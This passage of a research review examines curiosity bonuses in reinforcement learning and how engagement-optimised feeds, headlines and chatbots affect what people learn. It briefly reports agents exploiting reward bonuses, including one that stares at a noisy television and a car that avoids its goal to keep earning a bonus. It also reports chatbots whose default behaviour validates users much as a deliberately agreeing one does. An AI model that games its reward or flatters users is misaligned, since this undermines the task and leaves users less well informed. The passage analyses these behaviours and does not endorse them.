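Suppose the potential is 10 in front of the television and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The agent earns 9.5 by walking up to the television. It then loses 0.5 for each further step it watches, and if it watches forever, these losses add up to 9.5 after discounting. If it instead walks away on the next step, it loses 10, which is also 9.5 after discounting. However long the agent stays, it gains nothing overall. In general, the potentials along the way cancel, and the total bonus depends only on where the agent started. The best policy for the task therefore remains the best with the bonus added, as Andrew Ng and colleagues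 proved in 1999.

That proof covers potentials that depend only on the current state, while curiosity also depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan and colleagues extend it to potentials based on the agent's whole history. For an ordinary agent learning a policy, the potential must have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, and from then on the best policy with the bonus is nearly the best for the task. Episodes must also have equal length, or the agent must receive the remaining bonuses when an episode ends early.

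Prediction error doesn't qualify, because it rises when the agent watches the television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One uses a model that stays fixed during an episode to measure how unfamiliar a state is. The other is a smoothed record of the best accuracy the agent's dynamics model has reached on a fixed set of transitions.

They tested this in a row of eight states, with a noisy television near the start and the task reward at the far end. An agent with a large enough ordinary curiosity bonus learned to watch the television and earned almost no task reward. An agent with the converted bonus found the task reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. The test was easy because the researchers set the unfamiliarity values by hand and made them higher in the half of the row that contained the reward.

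The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. In another test, a car had to climb out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the same distance as a potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal but didn't help the car learn. A potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far did help.

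Shaping also depends on an outside reward. Without one, a bonus that eventually cancels out gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, so an open-ended agent needs some other way to tell useful learning from trivia.

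## Laboratory experiments with people

Many researchers have assumed that people don't share the noisy-TV problem, presumably because people soon get bored of watching static. A laboratory experiment can test this. The experimenters decide what is random and what earns money, and they draw lots to decide who sees what. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. Experimenters can also ask people what they believe before and after, and compare the answers with the facts. But they usually see people only once, for a short time and with little at stake.

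### Fifty random pictures

Modirshanechi and colleagues asked people to find their way through a world of 61 states, each shown on a screen as a picture with three grey discs below it. Clicking a disc led to another picture. Three of the pictures were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants had to reach a goal five times, starting again near the beginning after each one, and received the money for every goal they reached. They knew what the goals looked like, but not how many other pictures there were or how the discs connected them.

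Six of the other pictures formed a path to the goals. At each step, one disc led forwards and another led to one of two traps, from which the participant had to start the path again. The remaining 50 pictures made up a random region, which participants could enter from the fourth picture on the path. Inside it, two of the three discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path. Participants earned nothing for reaching any of the 50 pictures. To make sure everyone saw the region at least once, the researchers connected it to whichever disc a participant tried first at the fourth picture.

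The path almost always ended at the same goal, since the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The researchers set that goal's value at random for each participant. Of the 57 participants left after exclusions, 21 had found 2 francs, 19 had found 3 and 17 had found 4. The 2-franc group had a good reason to keep looking, since going straight back to the known goal every time would earn 10 francs in all, while finding the 4-franc goal on the remaining four searches would bring the total to 18. The 4-franc group knew they had already found the best prize and could earn the maximum by returning to it in five or six clicks.

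During the first search, before anyone had found a goal, participants learned to avoid the traps but not the random region. From the first half of that search to the second, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about as much. In the later searches, people who had found a less valuable goal took longer to return to it (the correlation with goal value was about −0.49) and spent more of their time among the random pictures (about −0.54). The 2-franc group's searches didn't get shorter from the second to the fifth. An ideal information-seeker would have learned what the random region was like and lost interest in it.

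Some of the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, although they could gain nothing there. The study may understate this behavior. Modirshanechi and colleagues removed four people who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later searches, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, which originally had only 20 members. If they were exploring rather than inattentive, the results leave out the most persistent explorers.

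Participants might have wandered because they were lost. To check, the researchers gave them a sheet at the end with pictures from the experiment, including one from the random region and one they had never seen, and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants drew each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. The researchers scored each drawing by the share of true links minus the share of false ones, so guessing would score about 0 and a perfect map 1. Group averages ranged from about 0.44 to 0.56. About 28% of participants connected the fourth picture to the one from the random region, and half of these had never made that jump, so they had probably understood that the disc could lead to any picture in the region. Nobody connected the fourth picture to the unfamiliar one.

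The drawings are good evidence that most people knew the way back, but not that the 2-franc group had any reason to give up on the random region. With 50 pictures appearing at random, seeing them all takes more than 200 jumps on average, and participants didn't know there were 50. Some of their searching was therefore sensible, as Modirshanechi and colleagues accept, but they argue that people searched more than they should have. The 4-franc group is a clearer case, but it was small, and only some of its members kept exploring.

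### Why novelty fits best

To find out what was attracting people, the researchers fitted four models to the clicks. Each model learned how much money every disc was likely to lead to. Three also learned how much intrinsic reward each disc would bring, and chose between discs by weighing the two. The intrinsic reward was novelty in one model, surprisal in another and information gain in the third. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty was the best explanation for most participants, with information gain second. Novelty also came first within each of the three prize groups. Simulated participants driven by novelty matched real participants most closely across 43 statistics, such as the share of time spent in the random region.

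The attraction can last because a picture's novelty depends on its share of all visits so far. If someone makes half their moves among the 50 random pictures, each of those gets about 1% of the visits, while each of the eight pictures on the path and in the traps gets about 6%. Each random picture then has 6.6 bits of novelty, and each of the others has 4. This gap is the same after a thousand clicks or ten thousand, whereas information gain would have faded by then.

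The novelty model predicted a participant's next click correctly more than 40% of the time in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of that improvement probably comes from people heading back to a goal they knew, which a model without novelty could also predict. The models with an intrinsic reward have 27 adjustable parameters each, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of the data rather than theories of how people think. Novelty was the best of four candidates, but the true explanation may be in none of them. It is also unclear whether the result applies to people who explore without a goal, for example when they watch something passively.

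Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random region to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos although they have other things to do. Both offer something unpredictable at every click, more like changing channels than watching static. The 4-franc group, which kept exploring after finding the best prize, is their closest parallel to the scroller. The comparison is suggestive, but videos in a feed can also be funny or informative, and a program selects them to suit the viewer. Neither was true of the random pictures. The experiment also had no penalty for spending time, so it doesn't show how quickly people would have stopped if each click had carried one.

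### Feeds ranked by different rules

The random pictures contained no claims, so they could waste people's time but not mislead them. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested feeds that could mislead people as well as waste their time. They published a longer version under the same title in 2026, with the same main findings.

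They first had nearly 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts. Each of six claims had 12 posts, half arguing for it and half against. Three claims were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were predictions that July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, would end that month lower than it had ended January, and that President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month. Only the first prediction came true.

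People could vote a post up, vote it down or pass, and the ranking rules used these votes. The chance of an upvote was 57% if the post matched what the voter already believed and 24% if it didn't. Posts that a classifier rated as more toxic got more votes, upvotes and downvotes combined.

About 1,000 new participants, half of them liberal and half conservative, gave their beliefs about the six claims on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw a feed of three posts on each claim and gave their beliefs again. Chance decided which of five rules had selected the posts:

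| Rule | Posts shown on each claim |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three of the twelve |
| Total engagement | Most votes, up and down together |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the participant's own political side |
| Bridging | Most even balance between liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the participant's own side |

Bridging-based ranking, which Aviv Ovadya proposed in 2022, promotes material that gets approval from people who usually disagree. X uses a bridging algorithm for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for one another's posts. The experiment used a very simple version that looked only at balance, so a post with ten upvotes from each side would have ranked above one with 150 from one side and 120 from the other.

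Bridging should bring opinions closer together, but when a question has a right answer, people can converge on a wrong one. In 2023, Burton therefore proposed intelligence-based ranking, which promotes posts likely to make a group's combined judgement more accurate. In the experiment, liberals with this kind of feed saw posts that many conservatives had upvoted and many liberals had passed over, and conservatives saw the reverse. The idea was that such posts might contain facts that one side ignored because they were inconvenient.

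For the opinion claims, Burton and colleagues measured consensus by how much the variance of people's beliefs fell. For the predictions they calculated two kinds of error:

individual error = average of (truth − belief)²

collective error = (truth − average belief)²

The truth is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose it didn't, and two people put its chances at 20 and 80. Their average individual error is (400 + 6,400)/2 = 3,400, and their collective error is 50² = 2,500. If they both move to 50, the individual error falls to 2,500, but the collective error stays the same. The difference between the two errors always equals the variance of the beliefs, so people can reduce their individual error just by moving towards one another.

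To compare the rules, Burton and colleagues drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from the participants who had seen each kind of feed. They then calculated how often a group with one kind of feed improved more than a group with another, and averaged the results over the three claims. An average of 50% means no difference between the two kinds of feed.

| Compared with | Bridging: better on consensus | Intelligence: better on collective accuracy | Intelligence: better on individual accuracy |
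|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 33% | – | – |

Bridging beat only personalised engagement on consensus, and lost to random posts about two times in three. Intelligence-based ranking did better, but lost heavily to total engagement on both kinds of accuracy. Burton says in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with both random and engagement-based ranking. The 2024 figures support the comparison with engagement-based ranking only for the personalised kind.

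Burton and colleagues call both sets of results partial support for their hypotheses. They had decided in advance to claim partial support if a rule beat at least one alternative more than 51% of the time. This is a low bar, because if all five rules were equally good, luck alone would put any given rule ahead of at least one other about four times in five.

### Liked more, but less accurate

The feed based on personalised engagement came last on consensus and on both kinds of accuracy. Yet participants gave its posts more upvotes and fewer downvotes than those of any other feed, and rated them as more insightful, by 0.30 to 0.71 standard deviations. Participants found the posts in the total engagement feed the least civil and the most emotional, and less insightful than those chosen by bridging or intelligence. But the beliefs of people with this feed became more accurate than those of people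 with intelligence-based feeds.

Ranking by engagement therefore can't be the whole problem, since one version did well on accuracy and the other did worst. The total rule counted everyone's votes, including angry ones, while the personalised rule counted only approval from the participant's own side. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, but the most likely explanation is that personalised feeds mostly showed people arguments their side already liked. Posts that people enjoyed less would have informed them better on the three predictions.

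The evidence about what people liked is firmer than the evidence about what they came to believe. Feeds chosen by total engagement or bridging were the same for everyone, so each rule was tested with only nine posts across the three predictions. If those nine happened to argue for the right outcomes, the rule would look good. Nobody could have known the outcomes when the participants read the posts, so even a careful argument could have moved people toward the wrong prediction. Burton and colleagues report that the results varied a lot between claims, as one would expect if they depended heavily on the particular posts.

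Burton and colleagues also describe the effects as large, which is easy to misread. The effects of 0.30 to 0.71 for insightfulness compare individuals, but the effects on beliefs compare groups of 100, and averaging over 100 people removes most of the variation between them. Individual accuracy was 0.82 standard deviations lower with personalised engagement than with intelligence-based ranking when groups were compared, but this corresponds to a gap less than a tenth as large between individuals. Each kind of feed had only about 200 readers, who were reused across the 10,000 groups. Burton and colleagues therefore left out the usual significance tests, because drawing more groups would have made any difference look significant. Their figures describe these participants well, but don't measure how likely a new set of participants would be to give the same ranking.

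A real feed is also far more elaborate than the experiment's, which showed three posts chosen from twelve. It learns from each user's history, and people read it for years. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen says the team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms as a first step. He adds that a feed that improves discussion would have little value if users left the platform. The experiment couldn't test whether users would leave, because participants had agreed to look at every feed they got. Researchers have since tried bridging on live platforms, where people are free to leave.

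Another experiment found a similar gap between how much people know and how much they think they know. *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes work by the psychologists Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner on algorithms that adapt information to a learner's behaviour. Learners could end up with a biased understanding of the subject and too much confidence in what they had got wrong. This makes the insightfulness ratings in the feed experiment less puzzling, because people who can't tell that a selection of material is one-sided have no reason to mark it down.

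### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

A chatbot can also give people the answers they would upvote. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

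People who talked to the agreeing chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot had similar results to the agreeing one for liking, enjoyment and effort.

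If a company measured engagement by ratings and return visits, the agreeing chatbot would score higher, but the challenging one would do better on the length of users' messages. A company that wanted users to return would probably choose the agreeing chatbot, even if they would have thought harder with the other.

It is less certain that they would have learned more. Participants reported their own learning, and in Burton and colleagues' experiment the feeds that people found most insightful left them with the least accurate beliefs. The longer replies are better evidence because they are behavior rather than self-report. But someone can write at length to defend a bad idea, and having to answer objections may lengthen a reply even when the objections are poor. A relationship problem also has no correct answer to check against, unlike a prediction about share prices, and in some cases the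 participant was presumably right and so was the chatbot that agreed.

Hall and Hart ask whether AI encourages lax thinking or people's preference for validation makes AI behave this way, and they lean towards the second explanation. Their experiment partly supports it, because people preferred the chatbot that validated them. But the experiment can't show how the default chatbot came to behave similarly to the validating one, which depends on how companies train language models to please their users.

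Lee points out that the experiment covered only one conversation on one kind of subject. People might come to trust a challenging chatbot over several months, or they might stop using it after a week. Lee also objects to treating disagreement as a goal in itself. Someone having a terrible day may need comfort first, and a chatbot that always disagrees is as useless as one that always agrees. A chatbot that brings up evidence the user has missed would help, but none of the three in the experiment was specifically that kind.

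The experiment also measured conversations, not the decisions people made afterwards. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and about 80 of them (about 18%) said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner.

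## Field experiments and audits on news sites and social media

Field experiments test changes on people who are browsing as usual and can ignore a headline or leave the site. Audits record what a platform's software selects for its users. Both are more realistic than laboratory studies, but most measure behaviour or feelings, and few have tested whether people learned anything.

### Headline tests at Upworthy

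Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, published stories about social issues and became famous for headlines that held back the point of the story. It tested several versions of nearly everything it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 of these tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Each article page had a sidebar suggesting other stories, and the software randomly chose the headline and image for one of them. The archive lists how many people saw each version and how many clicked. Every version led to the same article, so any difference in clicks came from the headline or image.

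One test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons. The one ending "But It Still Crushed Me" got clicks from 1.10% of the people who saw it, while one beginning "What She Says About These Cartoons" got clicks from 0.66%. The first headline's click rate was two thirds higher, although both led to the same information.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 22,743 of the tests, with about 105,000 variants. Many tests varied only the image, and removing these and similar cases left 12,448. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 views.

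Sad words also raised clicks, while joyful and fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to attract clicks, because earlier research linked both to sharing. They suggest that people share in public, with their reputation in mind, but click in private. If so, a program that learns from clicks and one that learns from shares will favour different stories, although both count as optimising engagement.

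*Linguistic effects on news headline success* found that longer and more general headlines got more clicks, as did those with words like "I" or "they". *Reading dies in complexity* found that headlines with simpler wording also got more clicks, but the correlation was only 0.022. Readers can't tell much from any of these features about whether an article is accurate or worth reading.

In some of the archive's tests, certain versions appeared much more often than others, which shouldn't happen if the software chooses at random. Matias (2024) traced the problem to 22% of the tests, run between June 2013 and January 2014. The most likely cause is a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It probably gave everyone the same version until the copy expired, then gave everyone the next one. The teams that studied negative words and linguistic features repeated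 their analyses without the suspect tests, and the results barely changed.

In Robertson and colleagues' data, the odds of a click were about 27% lower when Upworthy was one standard deviation older, whereas one standard deviation more negative words raised the odds by only 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues infer that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. That is plausible, but the site's age was not randomised, and its stories and audience may also have changed over time.

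### How much a headline should hold back

Loewenstein's theory of curiosity implies that a headline can reveal too much or too little. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, tested this by scoring headlines for concreteness from 0 to 5. Each score is the average of the ratings people had previously given the headline's individual words for how far each names something they can perceive. "Tomato" has a 5 and "idea" has 1.62, and names of people, places and organisations automatically get a 5. To check the scores, the researchers had 176 people rate 320 headlines, and these ratings correlated with the scores at 0.61.

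They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests in which the image stayed the same. When all the headlines in a test were vague, the more concrete ones did better. At the vague extreme, their model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a fairly concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one. Clicks therefore peak at a middle level of concreteness, as the theory predicts. But adding detail raised clicks only in the range that covered 8.7% of the tests, and lowered them in the range that covered 50.9%. Upworthy's regular readers may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines, so the balance could be different elsewhere.

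The detail that a headline leaves out is often the useful part. A household that reads "Water off in Elm Street, Tuesday 9 to 12" has all the information it needs and no reason to click. *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people found a story interesting but didn't open it because the headline had already told them enough. A site that learns from clicks counts such a headline as a failure. Concrete headlines can also be false. "Sedatives found in city tap water" names several perceptible things but isn't true.

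### Whether clickbait works

Headlines that withhold information are one kind of clickbait, a loose term for headlines written to make people click. Experiments on whether such headlines work have had mixed results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected nine results comparing curiosity headlines with plain summaries. The curiosity headlines did better in two, the summaries did better in three, and there was no clear difference in the other four.

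Molina and colleagues gave 149 people eight headlines each. Seven each had one typical clickbait feature, such as a question, a list or the word "this", and the eighth had none. Participants could press "read more" under any headline. The plain headline got 84 presses, while the others got between 55 and 77. It also aroused the most curiosity, averaging 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.51 to 4.12 for the others. But the headlines were about different stories, and one of the plain ones announced a secret deal that would let Iran expand its nuclear programme, which would probably interest readers without clickbait. A second experiment avoided this problem by putting different headlines on a single story, and clickbait again aroused no more curiosity than the plain version.

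In a third study, Molina and colleagues ran real headlines through four programs for detecting clickbait. All four agreed only 47% of the time, though that is more than the one time in eight expected if each had flipped a coin. The three programs used in the first study were each at least 90% accurate by their own standards, but those standards differed. One was trained on headlines labelled by volunteers, and the other two on labels based on who had published the headline. A platform that demoted clickbait would therefore demote a rather different set of stories depending on which program it used.

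Some of the conflict disappears if readers respond to how much a headline reveals. Adding a question or a "this" could then put readers off a headline that was already vague but attract them to a very detailed one. Studies that sort headlines into clickbait and everything else would get different results depending on how much their headlines revealed to begin with.

### After the click

A clickbait headline doesn't necessarily lead to an uninformative article. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which everyone read the same neutral report on employment figures. Some saw it under a plain headline about whether Trump's economic policies were working, while others saw a version that began by saying the opposing party wouldn't like the news. The headline had no detectable effect on how much participants remembered,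 as tested by three factual questions about the report, or on how much they trusted the media or how they felt about the two parties. The result was the same for paid survey-takers and for people who had clicked on an eye-catching Facebook advertisement. But the researchers chose the article, so they couldn't measure what people lose when a clickbait headline draws them away from a better article.

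To improve its ranking, Facebook measured how long people spent reading a story after clicking on it, according to the same paper. In November 2013, it began to demote stories that readers quickly left to return to Facebook. Upworthy had more than 80 million visitors a month before the change and 20 million a year later. The paper attributes the drop to Facebook's change, but click rates on Upworthy's own site were also falling during that period, so readers may have been tiring of the style too.

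Time spent reading is a better signal than a click because it is measured after the reader has seen the article. It should detect what *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* calls deceptive clickbait, in which the headline misrepresents the story, but it won't detect a false story that matches its headline. Someone who clicks on the sedatives story, for example, will probably read to the end.

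Facebook went further in 2016 and 2017 with a classifier for headlines that withheld information or misled readers. An industry report cited in the paper found that such headlines then largely disappeared from the most-shared posts, but people were sharing more partisan material. Publishers could still appeal to loyalty and dislike without withholding anything from the headline.

### What Twitter's ranking added

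People who see a lot of angry posts may have chosen to follow angry accounts, so to find out what a platform adds, researchers need to compare the posts it selects with those users would otherwise have seen from the accounts they follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

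The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed, roughly what a chronological timeline would have shown. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side.

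The engagement timeline was angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a score that far above the average is at about the 68th percentile. Hostility to the other political side was higher by 0.24 standard deviations, and so was the strength of the tweets' political leaning. The differences in anger were greater for political tweets than for tweets in general:

| Engagement timeline compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
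|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers also felt slightly happier (by 0.12 standard deviations) after reading the engagement timeline's tweets, so the algorithm was selecting for several kinds of strong emotion. After reading its political tweets, they viewed the other side less favorably (by 0.17 standard deviations) and their own side more favorably (by 0.08).

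The last row of the table matters most for choosing a training signal. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement timeline. But users who were asked about individual tweets barely preferred its selection overall, and they preferred the chronological selection on politics. One possible explanation is that people read political quarrels on impulse and regret it, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Another is that they are reluctant to tell a researcher that they want more hostile tweets.

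Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets, and the pattern was similar, so the results on emotion and hostility don't depend only on the participants' judgement. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts that it has already shown them. The audit may therefore understate how much the algorithm changes what people see.

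Nobody checked whether the tweets were true. Anger is a poor indicator of accuracy, because people can be angry in an accurate tweet about a scandal and cheerful in a false one about a miracle cure.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third timeline. Each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had judged got 1 point if they wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

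This timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement timeline. Its tweets were also less partisan and less often hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two timelines in how people felt about either side after reading.

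A feed can therefore become more pleasant and less informative at the same time. Posts that could correct a reader's mistake about a political question will often come from the other side, and the new timeline removed those posts. In Burton and colleagues' laboratory experiment, too, feeds based on approval from a person's own side left people with the least accurate beliefs.

When two tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues put the one without hostility first instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile tweets without making the timeline more one-sided. The results might also be better on a real platform, which has many more posts to choose from. The study chose from only about twenty, half of them picked for engagement, and few may have been civil posts from the other side.

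### Five alternative feeds for six months

The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (March 2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues changed people's feeds for months and then tested their knowledge.

The 9,386 participants were Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. They installed a browser extension that intercepted posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five alternative ranking programs or to the platform's own order. Three of the programs had won a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election.

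The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk means that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than 5% of the time. "Polarisation" is how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other.

| Program | What it did to the feed | Polarisation | User experience | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 |
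| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.028 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with others that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.019 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on public issues with others likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.089 |
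| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.024 |

Polarisation fell slightly, with the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrinking by about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's own ranking already maximises the time people spend there. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can sometimes improve its feed without losing engagement.

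None of the programs had a detectable effect on news knowledge, the outcome closest to informativeness. In each survey, participants saw five political headlines and marked each as true, false or unsure. The researchers took the headlines from the top stories on Google News and altered some to make them false, such as "Google is not an illegal monopoly, federal court rules".

This is weaker evidence than the results on polarisation. A five-headline quiz is a crude test, and the margin of error was nearly four times as large for knowledge as for polarisation. For all five programs combined, the plausible range is from a loss of about 0.11 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.07. The study could therefore have missed a gain in knowledge as large as the drop in polarisation, though it probably wouldn't have missed a substantial one.

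The average may also hide a difference between groups. Among participants who weren't Democrats, news knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations under the alternative programs, while among Democrats it rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05. The difference is hard to dismiss as chance. But the analysis, as Stray and colleagues describe it, appears to assume that quiz scores would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. The quiz changed from survey to survey, so a few headlines that happened to be easier for Democrats could have produced this gap even if the feeds had no effect.

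### Adding news without adding knowledge

The Add News program should have had the best chance of raising knowledge, because its designers built it for that purpose. They selected outlets that two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. They gave half of the weight to moderate outlets and a quarter each to left-leaning and right-leaning ones. To choose posts for a user, the program sampled the user's recent feed and looked for news posts on similar subjects. It limited added news to 15% of a user's daily posts.

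The program's estimated effect on knowledge was −0.089 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero and extends to a gain of only about 0.04. It reduced polarisation more than any of the other programs, but it also had the worst effect on user experience.

The most likely reason participants did not learn is that they saw too little of the news. Those in this part of the experiment spent an average of about eight minutes a day on the three platforms on their computers. If they gave every post equal time, 15% of that is little more than a minute a day. The extension had no access to their phones, where most social media use takes place. Many participants had probably also heard the top political stories elsewhere, so they had little to learn from the added posts.

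Personalisation may also have hindered learning. A baseball fan whose feed gained reliable baseball news would have done no better on a question about a court ruling, though the baseball news may have been more useful to that fan than news of the ruling. Choosing reliable outlets is a fairly good way to provide accurate news, but neither that choice nor a short quiz on national politics can show whether the news is new or useful to a given reader.

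The user experience score combined four questions, which covered meaningful connections with other people, things that had affected the participant badly, content that seemed bad for the world, and whether the participant had learned something useful or important. The drop could have come from any of these. Stray and colleagues suggest the score fell because news is often upsetting and the posts came from accounts that participants hadn't chosen to follow. A platform that judged the program by users' reports would probably have switched it off, and on this evidence its users would have lost no measurable knowledge.

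### Turning the algorithm off

Experiments have given mixed results on whether replacing engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed is an improvement. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 that randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active and shifted towards conservative opinions on some issues. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect, and neither move changed how users felt about the two parties.

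These outcomes don't show whether people became better or worse informed. There is no correct answer to which policies should have priority, and people's views can shift right or left whether their knowledge of the facts improves or worsens. The finding that the algorithm gave less space to posts from traditional news organisations is closer to the question of accuracy, but it concerns who published the posts rather than whether they were true.

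*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. People given a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge didn't change significantly. These results go against the simple view that engagement ranking is to blame.

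A chronological feed also drops the ranking terms that push down clickbait and unreliable publishers, so the increase doesn't mean that engagement prediction had been keeping untrustworthy content out. Facebook's ordinary feed may also have contained less untrustworthy content than usual. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation in force for part of the experiment.

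In a companion experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. These people clicked and reacted less and saw less content from untrustworthy sources. They also saw less political news overall, and their knowledge of the news declined. Reshares had evidently been bringing them true stories as well as false ones. This is the clearest case among these experiments of engagement and information declining together, although Guess and colleagues were unsure how far the decline in knowledge would apply to Facebook users in general.

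### More listening, less variety

Engagement and novelty also don't always increase together. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users. Some got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and the rest got the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and background.

Personalised recommendations on Spotify raised podcast listening by about 29% but reduced the variety of podcasts that the average user listened to by about 12%. Variety across all users together rose by about 6%, because different people were now listening to different podcasts. If Spotify had measured only this combined variety, it would have missed the decline for the typical user. Less variety doesn't always mean less novelty, since a listener with a narrower range can still hear a new episode every day.

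## Observational data and user surveys

Spotify could attribute the changes in listening to its recommendations because it chose at random who received them. Observational studies lack random assignment and instead analyse records of what people did anyway. These records may cover millions of users over many years, but a correlation in them need not be causal. Researchers use surveys and interviews to learn whether people found an item new or worth having, which the records leave out.

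### False stories on Twitter

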